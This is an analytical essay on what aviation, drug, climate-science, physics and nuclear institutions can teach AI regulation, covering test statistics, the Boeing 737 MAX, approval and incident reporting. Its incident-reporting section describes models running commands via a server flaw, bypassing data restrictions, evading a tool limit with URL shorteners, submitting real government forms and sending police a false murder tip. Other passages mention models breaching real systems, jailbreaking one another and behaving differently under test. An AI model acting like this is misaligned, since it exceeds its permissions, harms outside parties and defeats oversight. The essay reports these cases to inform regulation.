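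Even in aviation, this method doesn't work for software, which doesn't wear out but fails when circumstances expose a mistake in it. Regulators instead examine how developers wrote and checked the program. For the most critical software, they expect developers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and to test every condition that affects a decision. Nobody can trace a safety requirement to particular weights in an AI model the way an aviation engineer traces one to lines of code. AI developers therefore lack both the known failure rates of mechanical parts and the records that trace requirements to code in aviation software.

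### What 10,000 clean trials show

Without a way to analyse a system's parts, AI developers have to rely more on tests of the whole system. The same formula shows how much those tests can establish.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
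| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate may be zero, but it may also be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. It probably would be if the model gave a wrong date, but not if it gave someone working instructions for a biological weapon. Aviation sets stricter limits for worse failures, and an AI regulator could usefully adopt that practice without copying anything else from the FAA.

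Trials of AI are cheaper than trials of aircraft, and many can run at the same time. If each trial cost one cent, 3 billion would cost $30 million, which a frontier developer could afford. However, someone would have to judge 3 billion answers. Another AI model could judge them, but the result would then be only as good as that model's judgement.

A harder problem is that the calculation assumes the trials are a random sample of real use. Testers can't think of everything that a billion users will ask, and some users will deliberately look for failures. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites research in which one AI model attacked another and often got past its safety restrictions in fewer than twenty attempts. A low failure rate on ordinary questions offers little protection against such an attacker. A model may also detect that it is being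 tested and behave differently, which an aircraft can't do.

The AI system that people use may differ from the one that testers examined. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that models increasingly gain capability after training, when someone gives them tools and a memory or lets them try a problem many times. A capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once may take only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts. In aviation, anyone who makes a major change to an aircraft needs approval for it. The same rule for AI would apply to thousands of businesses that build products on someone else's model.

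Developers often add a second model to check the first, but they can't easily reach a low failure rate this way. If each model let through one dangerous request in 1,000, and their mistakes were independent, both would let through only one in a million. But if the two models learned from similar data and tend to miss the same requests, the combined rate could stay close to one in 1,000. Adding a different kind of check, such as limits on what the model can connect to, would help more than adding more similar models.

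### The Boeing 737 MAX

Certification also depends on who does the checking. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. It has done this for decades, and American air travel became extremely safe under this arrangement. The arrangement was also in place when the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017.

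The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed 157 people on 10 March 2019.

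The rule against single points of failure should have prevented this, but Boeing had not rated a false activation of MCAS as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Late in development, Boeing made the software able to move the tail about four times as far as first planned, and key FAA officials didn't learn the full significance of the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that Boeing had concealed important information, that the FAA had supervised the company poorly, and that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had not passed on problems they knew about.

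Monitoring after the first crash didn't work well either. The FAA reminded pilots of an emergency procedure but let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash came three months later. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the United States followed on 13 March, after most other countries.

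Delegation probably wasn't the only cause, since FAA engineers who did all the work themselves might also have overestimated how fast pilots would react. But the case is a warning for AI. Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so a regulator would find it even harder than the FAA did to work without the companies' help. Amodei's private testers would be more independent than a developer's own staff, though less so if developers could choose and pay them. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the United States has only about five frontier laboratories, so government testers might be faster as well as more independent. The FAA delegated partly because it oversees far more manufacturers than that.

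Defenders of the FAA can point out that the system corrected itself after the MAX crashes killed 346 people. Investigators found the cause, regulators grounded the plane for 20 months while Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation. How well this would work for AI depends largely on whether the first serious failure is small enough to learn from.

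### How the FDA approves a drug

Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, complains that people who want "an FDA for AI" rarely say what they mean by it. He defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator makes a company run experiments on a new product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. The FDA doesn't regulate most food this way, because it inspects food but doesn't approve most of it in advance.

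A company first tests a new drug on animals. It then needs the FDA's permission to begin trials on people. In phase I, researchers give the drug mainly to healthy volunteers to look for basic toxicity. In phases II and III, they give it to patients to find out whether it works and how safe it is. The company submits all the results in a huge dossier, and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. After approval, the FDA can ask for further trials, change the label or withdraw the drug.

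Drug regulators accept much weaker evidence of safety than aircraft regulators do. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 1,000 cases among a million patients. The FDA can accept such a risk because sick people may benefit from the drug and doctors will report at least some of the harm. Monitoring after approval is therefore essential, but companies are slow to do their part. Carpenter cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that, five years later, companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies.

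The FDA also has influence over drug companies because they make most of their profit from new products. They will need its approval again, so they have good reason not to mislead it. The same might apply to AI, where frontier developers release new models every few months and would have an even stronger reason to stay on good terms with a regulator.

The pace of drug approval would not work for AI. Amodei says that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the process, by which time an AI model would be long obsolete. In the same essay in which he asks for approval of AI models, he argues that the FDA is too slow and should accept computer simulations in place of some trials. These positions are consistent, but they show that he wants to draw only a limited lesson from the FDA.

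### How well AI fits drug approval

Carpenter lists the conditions that drug approval depends on and finds that AI may lack several of them. He treats whether AI meets them as an open question and says that some could develop later.

#### An unclear product

A drug is the same molecule in every patient, so researchers can combine results from thousands of people. AI models are harder to tell apart. Anyone with a model's weights can produce a variant with little computing power by using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added numbers instead of all the weights. If every variant needs approval, the regulator will have too many to examine carefully, but if variants are exempt, dangerous ones will be released without review. Carpenter notes that the problem gets worse if models begin to create new models.

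The FDA has managed to regulate AI products that have a clear purpose. By May 2024 it had approved over 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favours an approval process for frontier models. An AI program that looks for tumours in scans has one task, and researchers can compare its answers with what doctors later find. A general model has no defined set of intended uses.

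#### Risks that nobody can measure

Doctors have spent more than a century learning what can go wrong with medicines. Liver damage, for instance, is common enough that researchers know how to detect it, how often to expect it and what it leads to. But people can't yet list the possible harms of AI, let alone estimate how likely they are.

Carpenter illustrates the difficulty with a model from insurance, in which

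expected harm per year = number of incidents per year × average cost of an incident.

Counting incidents isn't enough to estimate the harm an AI model could cause. Suppose a hypothetical model causes ten incidents a year, each costing $1 million, for a total of $10 million. If one incident in 1,000 instead costs $100 billion, the expected harm rises to about $1 billion a year. Investigators who had studied 500 incidents would still have a 61% chance of never having seen a $100 billion incident, so their records could miss almost all of the expected harm.

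To deal with harms that haven't happened yet, Carpenter suggests "speculative pathology", in which people and AI models invent detailed accounts of what could go wrong, much as armed forces do in war games. These accounts could help testers decide what to look for. He warns against basing the rules on the most horrifying story, because a story doesn't show how likely its events are.

#### Harm that spreads

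Unlike liver damage from a drug, harm from AI can spread from one victim to others, as with a computer virus that a model helped to write. Bad results from a small trial might then come too late to protect everyone else. Carpenter also thinks countries would need to coordinate their rules much more than they do for medicines, since developers may move to places with lax requirements and the harm could cross borders anyway.

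#### Hidden development

A company cannot easily test or sell a new drug in secret, because it needs hospitals, patients, doctors and usually insurers who will pay for the drug. An AI developer can train and test a model in private. Carpenter, like OpenAI, suggests detecting large training runs by the computing power and energy they use. A failed drug also does little harm in storage, whereas someone could steal a failed AI model and use it.

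Of the four difficulties, hidden development is the least serious for now, because the companies that Amodei wants to regulate are few and well known. The lack of agreed measurements is more serious. After the June 2026 directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The government had used a veto before anyone had agreed on the test, and only later discussed with Anthropic a common technical framework for judging ways round a model's safety controls.

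Supporters of approval recognise the problem. *Certified Safe* sets out several steps that should come before approval, and in its framework, Anthropic (2026) calls the evaluation of frontier AI a young discipline. Carpenter points out that drug regulation took most of a century to develop. He suggests that governments might begin with lighter rules, such as registering models and reporting problems, and use what they learn to decide whether approval is worth trying.

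### The case against approval before release

Some critics reject this approach entirely. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), published by the free-market American Enterprise Institute, argues that a drug has fixed chemical properties and therefore measurable risks, while an AI model can respond to an almost endless range of requests. Lyons says that officials can't certify models as safe if developers can't stop them from inventing facts, and that a certificate would give people false confidence. Lyons also expects the cost of approval to protect large companies from new competitors.

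He would rely on companies' own judgement and on lawsuits after harm occurs. His main example is Anthropic's decision to withhold a model called Mythos from the public when the company's tests showed that the model could find and exploit serious software flaws. No law required this. Anthropic gave a small group of companies access so they could strengthen their defences.

Lyons is right that a certificate can't guarantee safety, but the developers he trusts face the same uncertainty. Carpenter makes this point about catastrophic risk, which neither companies nor governments know how to measure. One company acted responsibly in the Mythos case, but that doesn't show that all of its competitors would. Lawsuits work well for many ordinary harms but poorly when the damage is greater than the company could pay. The objection about competition is weaker against Amodei's plan than against licensing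 in general, because his revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most start-ups.

Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, accepts some testing before release but thinks regulators should concentrate on what AI systems do afterwards, because nobody can certify how a model will behave with a tool that doesn't exist yet. He proposes an "AI Safety Management System" that would continuously assess real behaviour. It would include stricter duties for systems that are more autonomous or reach more people, and legal protection for companies that disclose and fix problems in good faith. He compares this to how we regulate drivers and doctors, who need a basic qualification and then answer for what they do.

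The comparison with people is limited because a flaw in a model is present in every copy at once, whereas a bad driver can be in only one car. Stoica's proposal is closer to aviation than he implies, because aviation regulators don't rely on a single certificate. Since 2018 the FAA has required airlines to run safety management systems, in which they look for hazards, decide how serious each one is, reduce the risk and check whether the remedy worked. In 2024, after the failures of the MAX, it extended the requirement to manufacturers such as Boeing.

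Continuous checks after release would help with the statistical weakness of pre-release tests. After a month of use, a developer might have a billion real interactions to study, compared with 10,000 trials based on guesses about what users would request. But the checks work only if the developer can see what its model is doing and switch it off. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers within hours, faster than airlines can repair a fleet. It can neither monitor nor withdraw an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Pre-release tests are the last chance to prevent harm from those models, so the case for requiring approval is stronger for them than for models that stay on the developer's computers.

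### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting may be the practice from aviation and medicine that transfers best to AI, because it doesn't require a fixed product, a known failure rate or an official who can say whether a model is safe. Someone has to notice that something went wrong, a rule has to specify what to report, and an organisation has to be able to learn from the reports and pass on the lessons.

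Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) illustrates what such reports might contain. It describes cases in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data, and used URL shorteners to avoid a limit on one of their tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic thought the practical effects were minimal.

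The details are more useful than the categories because they suggest what to fix. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* recounts that one unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step but submitted a form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and added safeguards, which blocked all the reported actions when the company tested them. This result is encouraging but not strong evidence, since Anthropic already knew about these cases and the next one may be different.

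The case that drew the most attention was a false tip about a murder. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a message about an unsolved killing through a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a certain street, although the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in or entering personal data but not submitting forms. The police system marked the message as spam, and no investigator acted on it.

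Anthropic found the message on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to discover the message and another nine to report it. A strict reporting deadline, such as three days after discovery, would have saved less than a week. To shorten the time before discovery, a rule would have to require developers to monitor their models' actions and check the records soon afterwards.

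Unlike an airliner crash, an AI model's mistake can go unnoticed in a company's records. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems. SecurityWeek reports that the review had missed a batch of records, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic found the batch only while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the other three. An outside investigator can therefore be useful before it reaches any conclusions, because the company has to look through its own files again.

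Three incidents in 141,000 records is about one in 47,000, but this is not a reliable estimate for ordinary use because the models were doing cybersecurity tests without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. A regulator would need to know how often people use a model and for what, just as aviation regulators know how many hours each type of aircraft flies. Without this information, the company that searches most thoroughly for incidents will appear to have the most dangerous models.

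Governments would also have to define an incident. Amodei's plan requires reports of safety incidents in his four areas, and a false tip to the police doesn't clearly belong to any of them, unless we count it as a small loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the United States passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks and still hasn't settled which incidents the law covers. Carpenter expects a standard system for AI to take considerable time and money, judging by the decades that drug regulators have spent on theirs.

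Companies need a reason to report honestly, too. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic reveals AI model submitted false homicide tip to police* quotes a Federal Trade Commission official as saying that immediate disclosure of incidents is "not optional". But if disclosure mainly brings punishment and bad publicity, a company may prefer not to search its records carefully. Aviation has a similar problem, and since 1976 NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI version could protect companies that report near misses promptly but not those that hide serious harm.

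Finally, the rules would have to cover testing before a model is released. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A reporting duty that applied only to deployed models would have missed the unreleased model that submitted a government form. Aviation and medicine both regulate testing. A company needs the FDA's permission before it gives an experimental drug to a volunteer, and test pilots have to fly over open water or thinly populated areas, whereas Anthropic was running its tests on the live internet.

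## Climate panels and physics laboratories as models for AI science

Inspectors and product regulators can't do much until someone finds out what AI systems can do and how they fail. Two institutions proposed as models, the IPCC and CERN, produce knowledge and leave control to others. The IPCC reviews published research, while CERN runs machines that physicists use for new research.

### How the IPCC works

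Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. Their delegates agree on the outline of a report and nominate experts, and an elected bureau of scientists picks the authors. The authors draft the report from published research, without doing experiments for it, and revise it after comments from other scientists and then from both scientists and governments. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 papers and addressed about 78,000 comments.

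Delegates and authors then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and a sentence stays only if the delegates agree to it. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, so governments can delete a true statement more easily than insert a false one. In 2014, for example, delegates removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by national income, though the material stayed in the full report.

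Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the whole cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate science has become more political. Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line so that they can't easily dismiss them later. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, but two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report at the UN climate talks. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen more than 60% since 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. The IPCC is therefore a much better precedent for getting governments to agree on facts than for getting them to act.

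### What the IPCC needs in order to work

The IPCC depends on a large public literature, shared measurements, and a subject that changes slowly enough for its reviews to stay useful.

Climate scientists can check one another's measurements because nobody owns the atmosphere. Anyone who distrusts the carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which began in 1958, can measure the air somewhere else. Outside scientists usually can't check a company's account of its own AI model this way, because they can't look inside the model. The July 2026 *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, found that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, and the developers largely design the tests. Open-weight models are a partial substitute because anyone can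 study them, but they don't show what a company's unreleased model does.

AI capability is also harder to measure than temperature. A thermometer works as well at 40 degrees as at 10, but an AI test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%, so it can barely distinguish a very good model from a better one. Models may also have memorised the answers during training.

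The speed of change is the most obvious difference. In 1979 American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC's likely range in 2021 was 2.5 to 4°C, so relying on the old estimate for those 42 years would not have badly misled anyone. But the UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The table shows how much longer those tasks would become during a review if the trend continued.

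| Time spent on the review | Growth in task length, doubling every seven months | Growth in task length, doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| One year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Six years | About 1,200 times | About 260,000 times |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last six years. But carbon dioxide in the air rises by only 3 or 4% in six years, while AI systems change more than that in a month, so even a yearly report on AI has to cover much faster change.

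A defender of the model can reply that the IPCC also started with less than it has now. Climate science was much smaller in 1988, and research groups later began running their models on common scenarios partly so that the IPCC could compare the results. An AI panel might likewise encourage developers to adopt common tests or a standard way of reporting incidents. This reply is more convincing about measurement than about access, because climate scientists had no commercial reason to withhold results from each other.

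### Two bodies that adapted the model

Governments have already tried to adapt the IPCC's design to AI, so we don't have to rely entirely on reasoning about preconditions.

The older of the two attempts is the International AI Safety Report, which countries requested at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writers had the final say (International AI Safety Report, *Second Key Update*, 2025). The report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and the safeguards against those risks.

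The UN panel has a wider scope, covering the opportunities and social effects of AI as well as the risks, but it has to leave out military uses. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026, with no more than two from any country. They first met on 3 March, published the *Preliminary Report* in July, and released a brief on a single incident in September.

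| Feature | IPCC | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hundreds, chosen for each report | 40, appointed for three years | More than 100, led by one chair |
| Governments' part in the text | Comment on drafts and approve the summary | None | Nominees comment on drafts |
| Main report | Every six to seven years | Every year | Every year |
| Shorter reports | Special reports | Thematic briefs | Key updates |
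| Policy recommendations | None | None | None |
| Power to demand company data | None, and little need for it | None | None |

Like the IPCC, both AI bodies review existing research, have international authors and are barred from recommending policies. They dropped the IPCC's line-by-line approval and long cycle. The UN panel also has no counterpart to the plenary of governments that sets the IPCC's rules. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role and that richer countries strongly opposed this. Unable to agree, they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own procedures.

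#### Speed

The adaptation solved the problem of speed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. Its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* came out on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

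Even so, the findings go out of date quickly. The July report gave 45% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, up from 8% sixteen months earlier. At that pace, a minister who read the report at the end of the year would probably have had an outdated idea of what AI could do.

Speed also leaves less time for criticism before publication. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the brief treats the incident mainly as a failure of the model, although OpenAI had built the system, set its goal and failed to secure it. They would rather hold the company liable. Their objection is partly about emphasis, because the panel does describe neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent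 International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). But an IPCC author would have had to answer such an objection in writing before publication.

#### Access to company data

The adaptation has done much less to improve access to evidence. For its brief, the panel drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on METR's independent investigation. If the companies had kept quiet, the panel would have had very little to review. Although it works faster than the IPCC, it too can only review evidence that somebody has released.

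One possible remedy is to include people from the companies. Oweke counts four of the panel's 40 members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, and The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* identifies panel member Joëlle Barral as an executive at Google DeepMind. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended a separate industry council to advise the experts. Both arrangements bring in people who know what to ask for, but neither obliges a company to answer, and an employee may not be free to talk about unpublished results.

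#### Independence and disagreement

In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that nobody could tell whether governments filtered the panel's findings. The UN says it neither reviews nor approves the findings. This doesn't address the other complaints, including that the panel relies on developers' own figures after warning readers about them, and that it doesn't explain how it chooses topics or what it does when members disagree.

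The complaint about disagreement is the most serious, because recording disagreement is part of the panel's mandate. Its report offers a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. IPCC authors state their level of confidence in their main findings and use terms with fixed definitions, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. The panel could adopt the IPCC's practice with very little extra work.

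Tucker and colleagues also want every member's financial interests made public. This would go further than the IPCC, whose authors disclose their interests confidentially to a committee.

Agreement between the two AI bodies may not be independent confirmation. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel's report cites the Safety Report for several central claims, including the claim that assurance about safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

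It is too early to know what the panel loses by not needing government approval. The United States has rejected global governance of AI and has not had to accept any of the panel's findings. But the panel might not have produced its July report if delegates had needed to approve it line by line.

### How CERN works

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. The founding convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to make its results public.

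CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, accelerates particles around a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva. The council approved it in 1994, and it first ran in 2008. In 2012 two teams of about 3,000 scientists each, working with separate detectors, announced that they had found the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted in 1964. The second detector was expensive, but it allowed one team to check the other.

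The arrangement works partly because the results have little commercial or military value. A government loses nothing when a rival reads about the Higgs boson, so it has little reason to demand secrecy or to leave and build its own collider. Frontier AI is valuable to companies and armies, so a country that helped pay for a joint model might well want to keep it from others.

CERN's collider is also still at the front of its field after 18 years, whereas AI chips fall behind within a few years. CERN has no richer competitor, but an AI laboratory with its budget would. CERN spends somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs a year, while the Federation of American Scientists puts investment in AI data centres above $400 billion, more than 200 times as much.

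Few governments outside the United States and China could pay for a frontier model alone, so one precondition for a joint laboratory does hold for most of the world. The UN panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for everyone else. The panel suggests that countries may have to pool their money, chips, energy and talent.

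### Two meanings of "CERN for AI"

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for at least two designs, which contradict each other on the most important points.

Some people want public computing facilities for AI research. In March 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes data for training AI, launched a petition for an international facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips, where researchers would build open models. A UN advisory body wanted a "distributed-CERN" spread over many countries. Kamel (2024) quotes that phrase with approval in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*. In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also compared a plan for large European computing centres to CERN, though companies could use the centres to develop products.

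Others want a single secure laboratory. In an April 2023 *Financial Times* article, the investor Ian Hogarth imagined an "island", a sealed facility where experts would work on the most powerful AI while governments banned such work everywhere else. He cited CERN as proof that an intergovernmental organisation could take the profit motive out of research. Later that year Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a similar body, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

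| Question | CERN | Public computing | Single secure laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | Physicists from many countries | Researchers, and sometimes companies | A small vetted staff |
| What happens to the results? | CERN publishes them | Researchers publish them, often with the weights | The laboratory keeps them until it judges them safe |
| May others do the same work? | Yes | Yes | No |
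| What is the main aim? | Discovery | Wider access | Preventing a disaster |

A "CERN for AI" could be designed to release the models it builds or to restrict access to them. Two governments could therefore both vote for one while expecting opposite policies, and discover the disagreement only when its researchers finish a model more capable than any before it.

#### The case for public computing

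Scientists outside AI companies can't reproduce a frontier model or study how one develops during training, so the companies decide which questions anyone investigates. A public facility would let outside scientists test safety methods on large models and publish both failures and successes. It could also serve people the market neglects. The UN panel finds that developers train models well for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages in use. None of this requires the United States and China to agree, and a facility well behind the frontier would still be useful.

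The main difficulty is that a facility large enough to matter could also do harm. At the speed assumed earlier for a training chip, 100,000 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, enough to reach California's threshold for a frontier model. If the researchers then published the weights, nobody could take them back. CERN has never had to decide whether a discovery was too dangerous to publish, so it offers no precedent. The facility could publish small models and restrict large ones, but it would need some of the secrecy that its supporters want to avoid.

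#### The case for a single secure laboratory

If the greatest danger comes from developers who race each other and cut corners, or from thieves who copy weights, a single laboratory deals with both. It has no competitor to beat, so it can stop for a year to study a problem. Guards and outside inspectors have only one site to cover. Member countries could share the benefits without each building the technology. No amount of public computing would achieve this, since adding another developer doesn't slow down the existing ones.

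But the laboratory works only if everyone else stops doing the same work, and CERN never needed to stop anyone. Governments would have to find undeclared training runs elsewhere, which raises all the problems of counting chips. They would also have to trust the laboratory with more power than any company has now, and they would lose the kind of check that CERN gets from two rival detectors. The closest precedent is the monopoly on dangerous nuclear work proposed in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. CERN's success isn't evidence that governments would accept a monopoly, though advocates of a single laboratory may prefer to mention CERN because it exists and people like it.

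## What history can teach when the resemblance is weak

The IAEA, the FAA, the IPCC and CERN each depend on conditions that AI only partly meets, so a close copy of any of them would probably disappoint. Defenders of historical comparison can accept this and still think that critics expect the wrong thing from history. An engineer can learn from a bridge that collapsed without wanting to build another like it. Hatz's review of research on the nuclear analogy contains the most systematic case for this view.

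### What researchers use nuclear history for

Hatz searched two databases of academic journals, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "atoms for peace". Hatz then screened titles, abstracts and introductions, followed up reference lists, and kept 43 works, which deal with four problems.

| Problem | A question that researchers take to nuclear history |
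|---|---|
| Early control of a powerful technology | Can scientists keep dangerous findings secret? |
| Security and strategy | What makes rival states race? |
| International institutions and agreements | Can inspectors tell permitted systems from banned ones? |
| Safety rules within a country | Who pays after a disaster? |

Hatz left out works that mention the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory in any depth, and works that make no recommendation about AI. The review would therefore omit the work of a historian who studied the IAEA closely and concluded that it holds no lessons for AI. It is good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but not of how often using it is worthwhile.

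Its main finding is that much of this research doesn't depend on AI being like nuclear technology. Researchers also use the nuclear case to borrow concepts, to learn what fails, and to widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss.

### Borrowing concepts

In a 2022 study that Hatz describes, Stafford and colleagues modelled competition in AI using the security dilemma from nuclear strategy, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe, and the patent race from economics, in which the first to finish takes most of the reward. They found that investment in safety can increase the total risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner, and that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

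Neither result depends on chips being like uranium. Anyone who doubts either result can examine the model's assumptions, such as how much faster a developer moves when it feels safer. A concept people can define without mentioning nuclear weapons can be useful no matter how much AI differs from them.

But borrowing a concept is not evidence that the conditions it depends on hold for AI. Hatz cites Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as an example of researchers reworking a nuclear idea for AI. The idea of deterrence helps people ask whether states could see each other's progress or identify a saboteur, but it gives no reason to expect that they could.

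### How a failure can warn us

It seems inconsistent to say that AI is too different from nuclear technology for the IAEA's successes to guide AI policy, but still treat the leaks from Los Alamos as a warning. If those differences rule out the first lesson, they might also rule out the second.

A past failure can serve as a warning about AI even when the resemblance is weak, because only the cause of that failure has to be present in AI. This is easier to show than that every precondition for a successful institution holds, which copying one would require. But we have to know the cause, and it is uncertain why the Baruch Plan failed, so the plan is a weaker warning than its fame suggests.

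It also matters whether the past case was easier or harder than AI.

| | Conditions were easier than for AI | Conditions were harder than for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The institution succeeded | Weak guide | Good reason for hope |
| The institution failed | Serious warning | Weak warning |

Secrets leaked even from Los Alamos, a remote military site. If secrecy is harder for an AI company with ordinary offices and a worldwide market, that difference strengthens the warning about leaks. In Baker's case for inspecting data centres, a difference makes a past success more encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors near nuclear warheads, and if warheads are more sensitive than data centres, that success is encouraging for AI.

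A past success can therefore teach us as much as a failure, as long as its differences from AI make AI the easier case. Usually some differences make AI easier to govern and others make it harder, and then someone has to judge which mattered most.

Hatz also counts it as a lesson when researchers find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is fair, but the nuclear case mainly provides a list of things to check, and most of the lesson comes from facts about AI, such as how easily people can copy software.

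### Widening the options

The early plans for international control of the atom make similar ideas for AI easier to discuss, because they show that serious people have considered such control before. Nuclear history also offers less dramatic options, such as insurance, that someone thinking only of inspectors might never consider. Some countries make the operator of a nuclear plant responsible for accident damage, whoever was at fault, and require it to carry insurance, often with a limit on what it has to pay. Hatz reports that Trout (2024) examines such rules as a model for AI disasters.

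A precedent can make an idea respectable without showing that it works. O'Keefe (2024) modelled his "Chips for Peace" proposal on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Under the proposal, countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and withhold important inputs from countries that stay out. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, although it also produced much of the system that now limits them. A government that borrows from Atoms for Peace should study both effects.

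A single famous precedent may also narrow officials' thinking, as a single story did for the students in Gick and Holyoak's experiments. Using history to widen the options therefore means looking at several precedents, including obscure ones.

### The critics' own precedents

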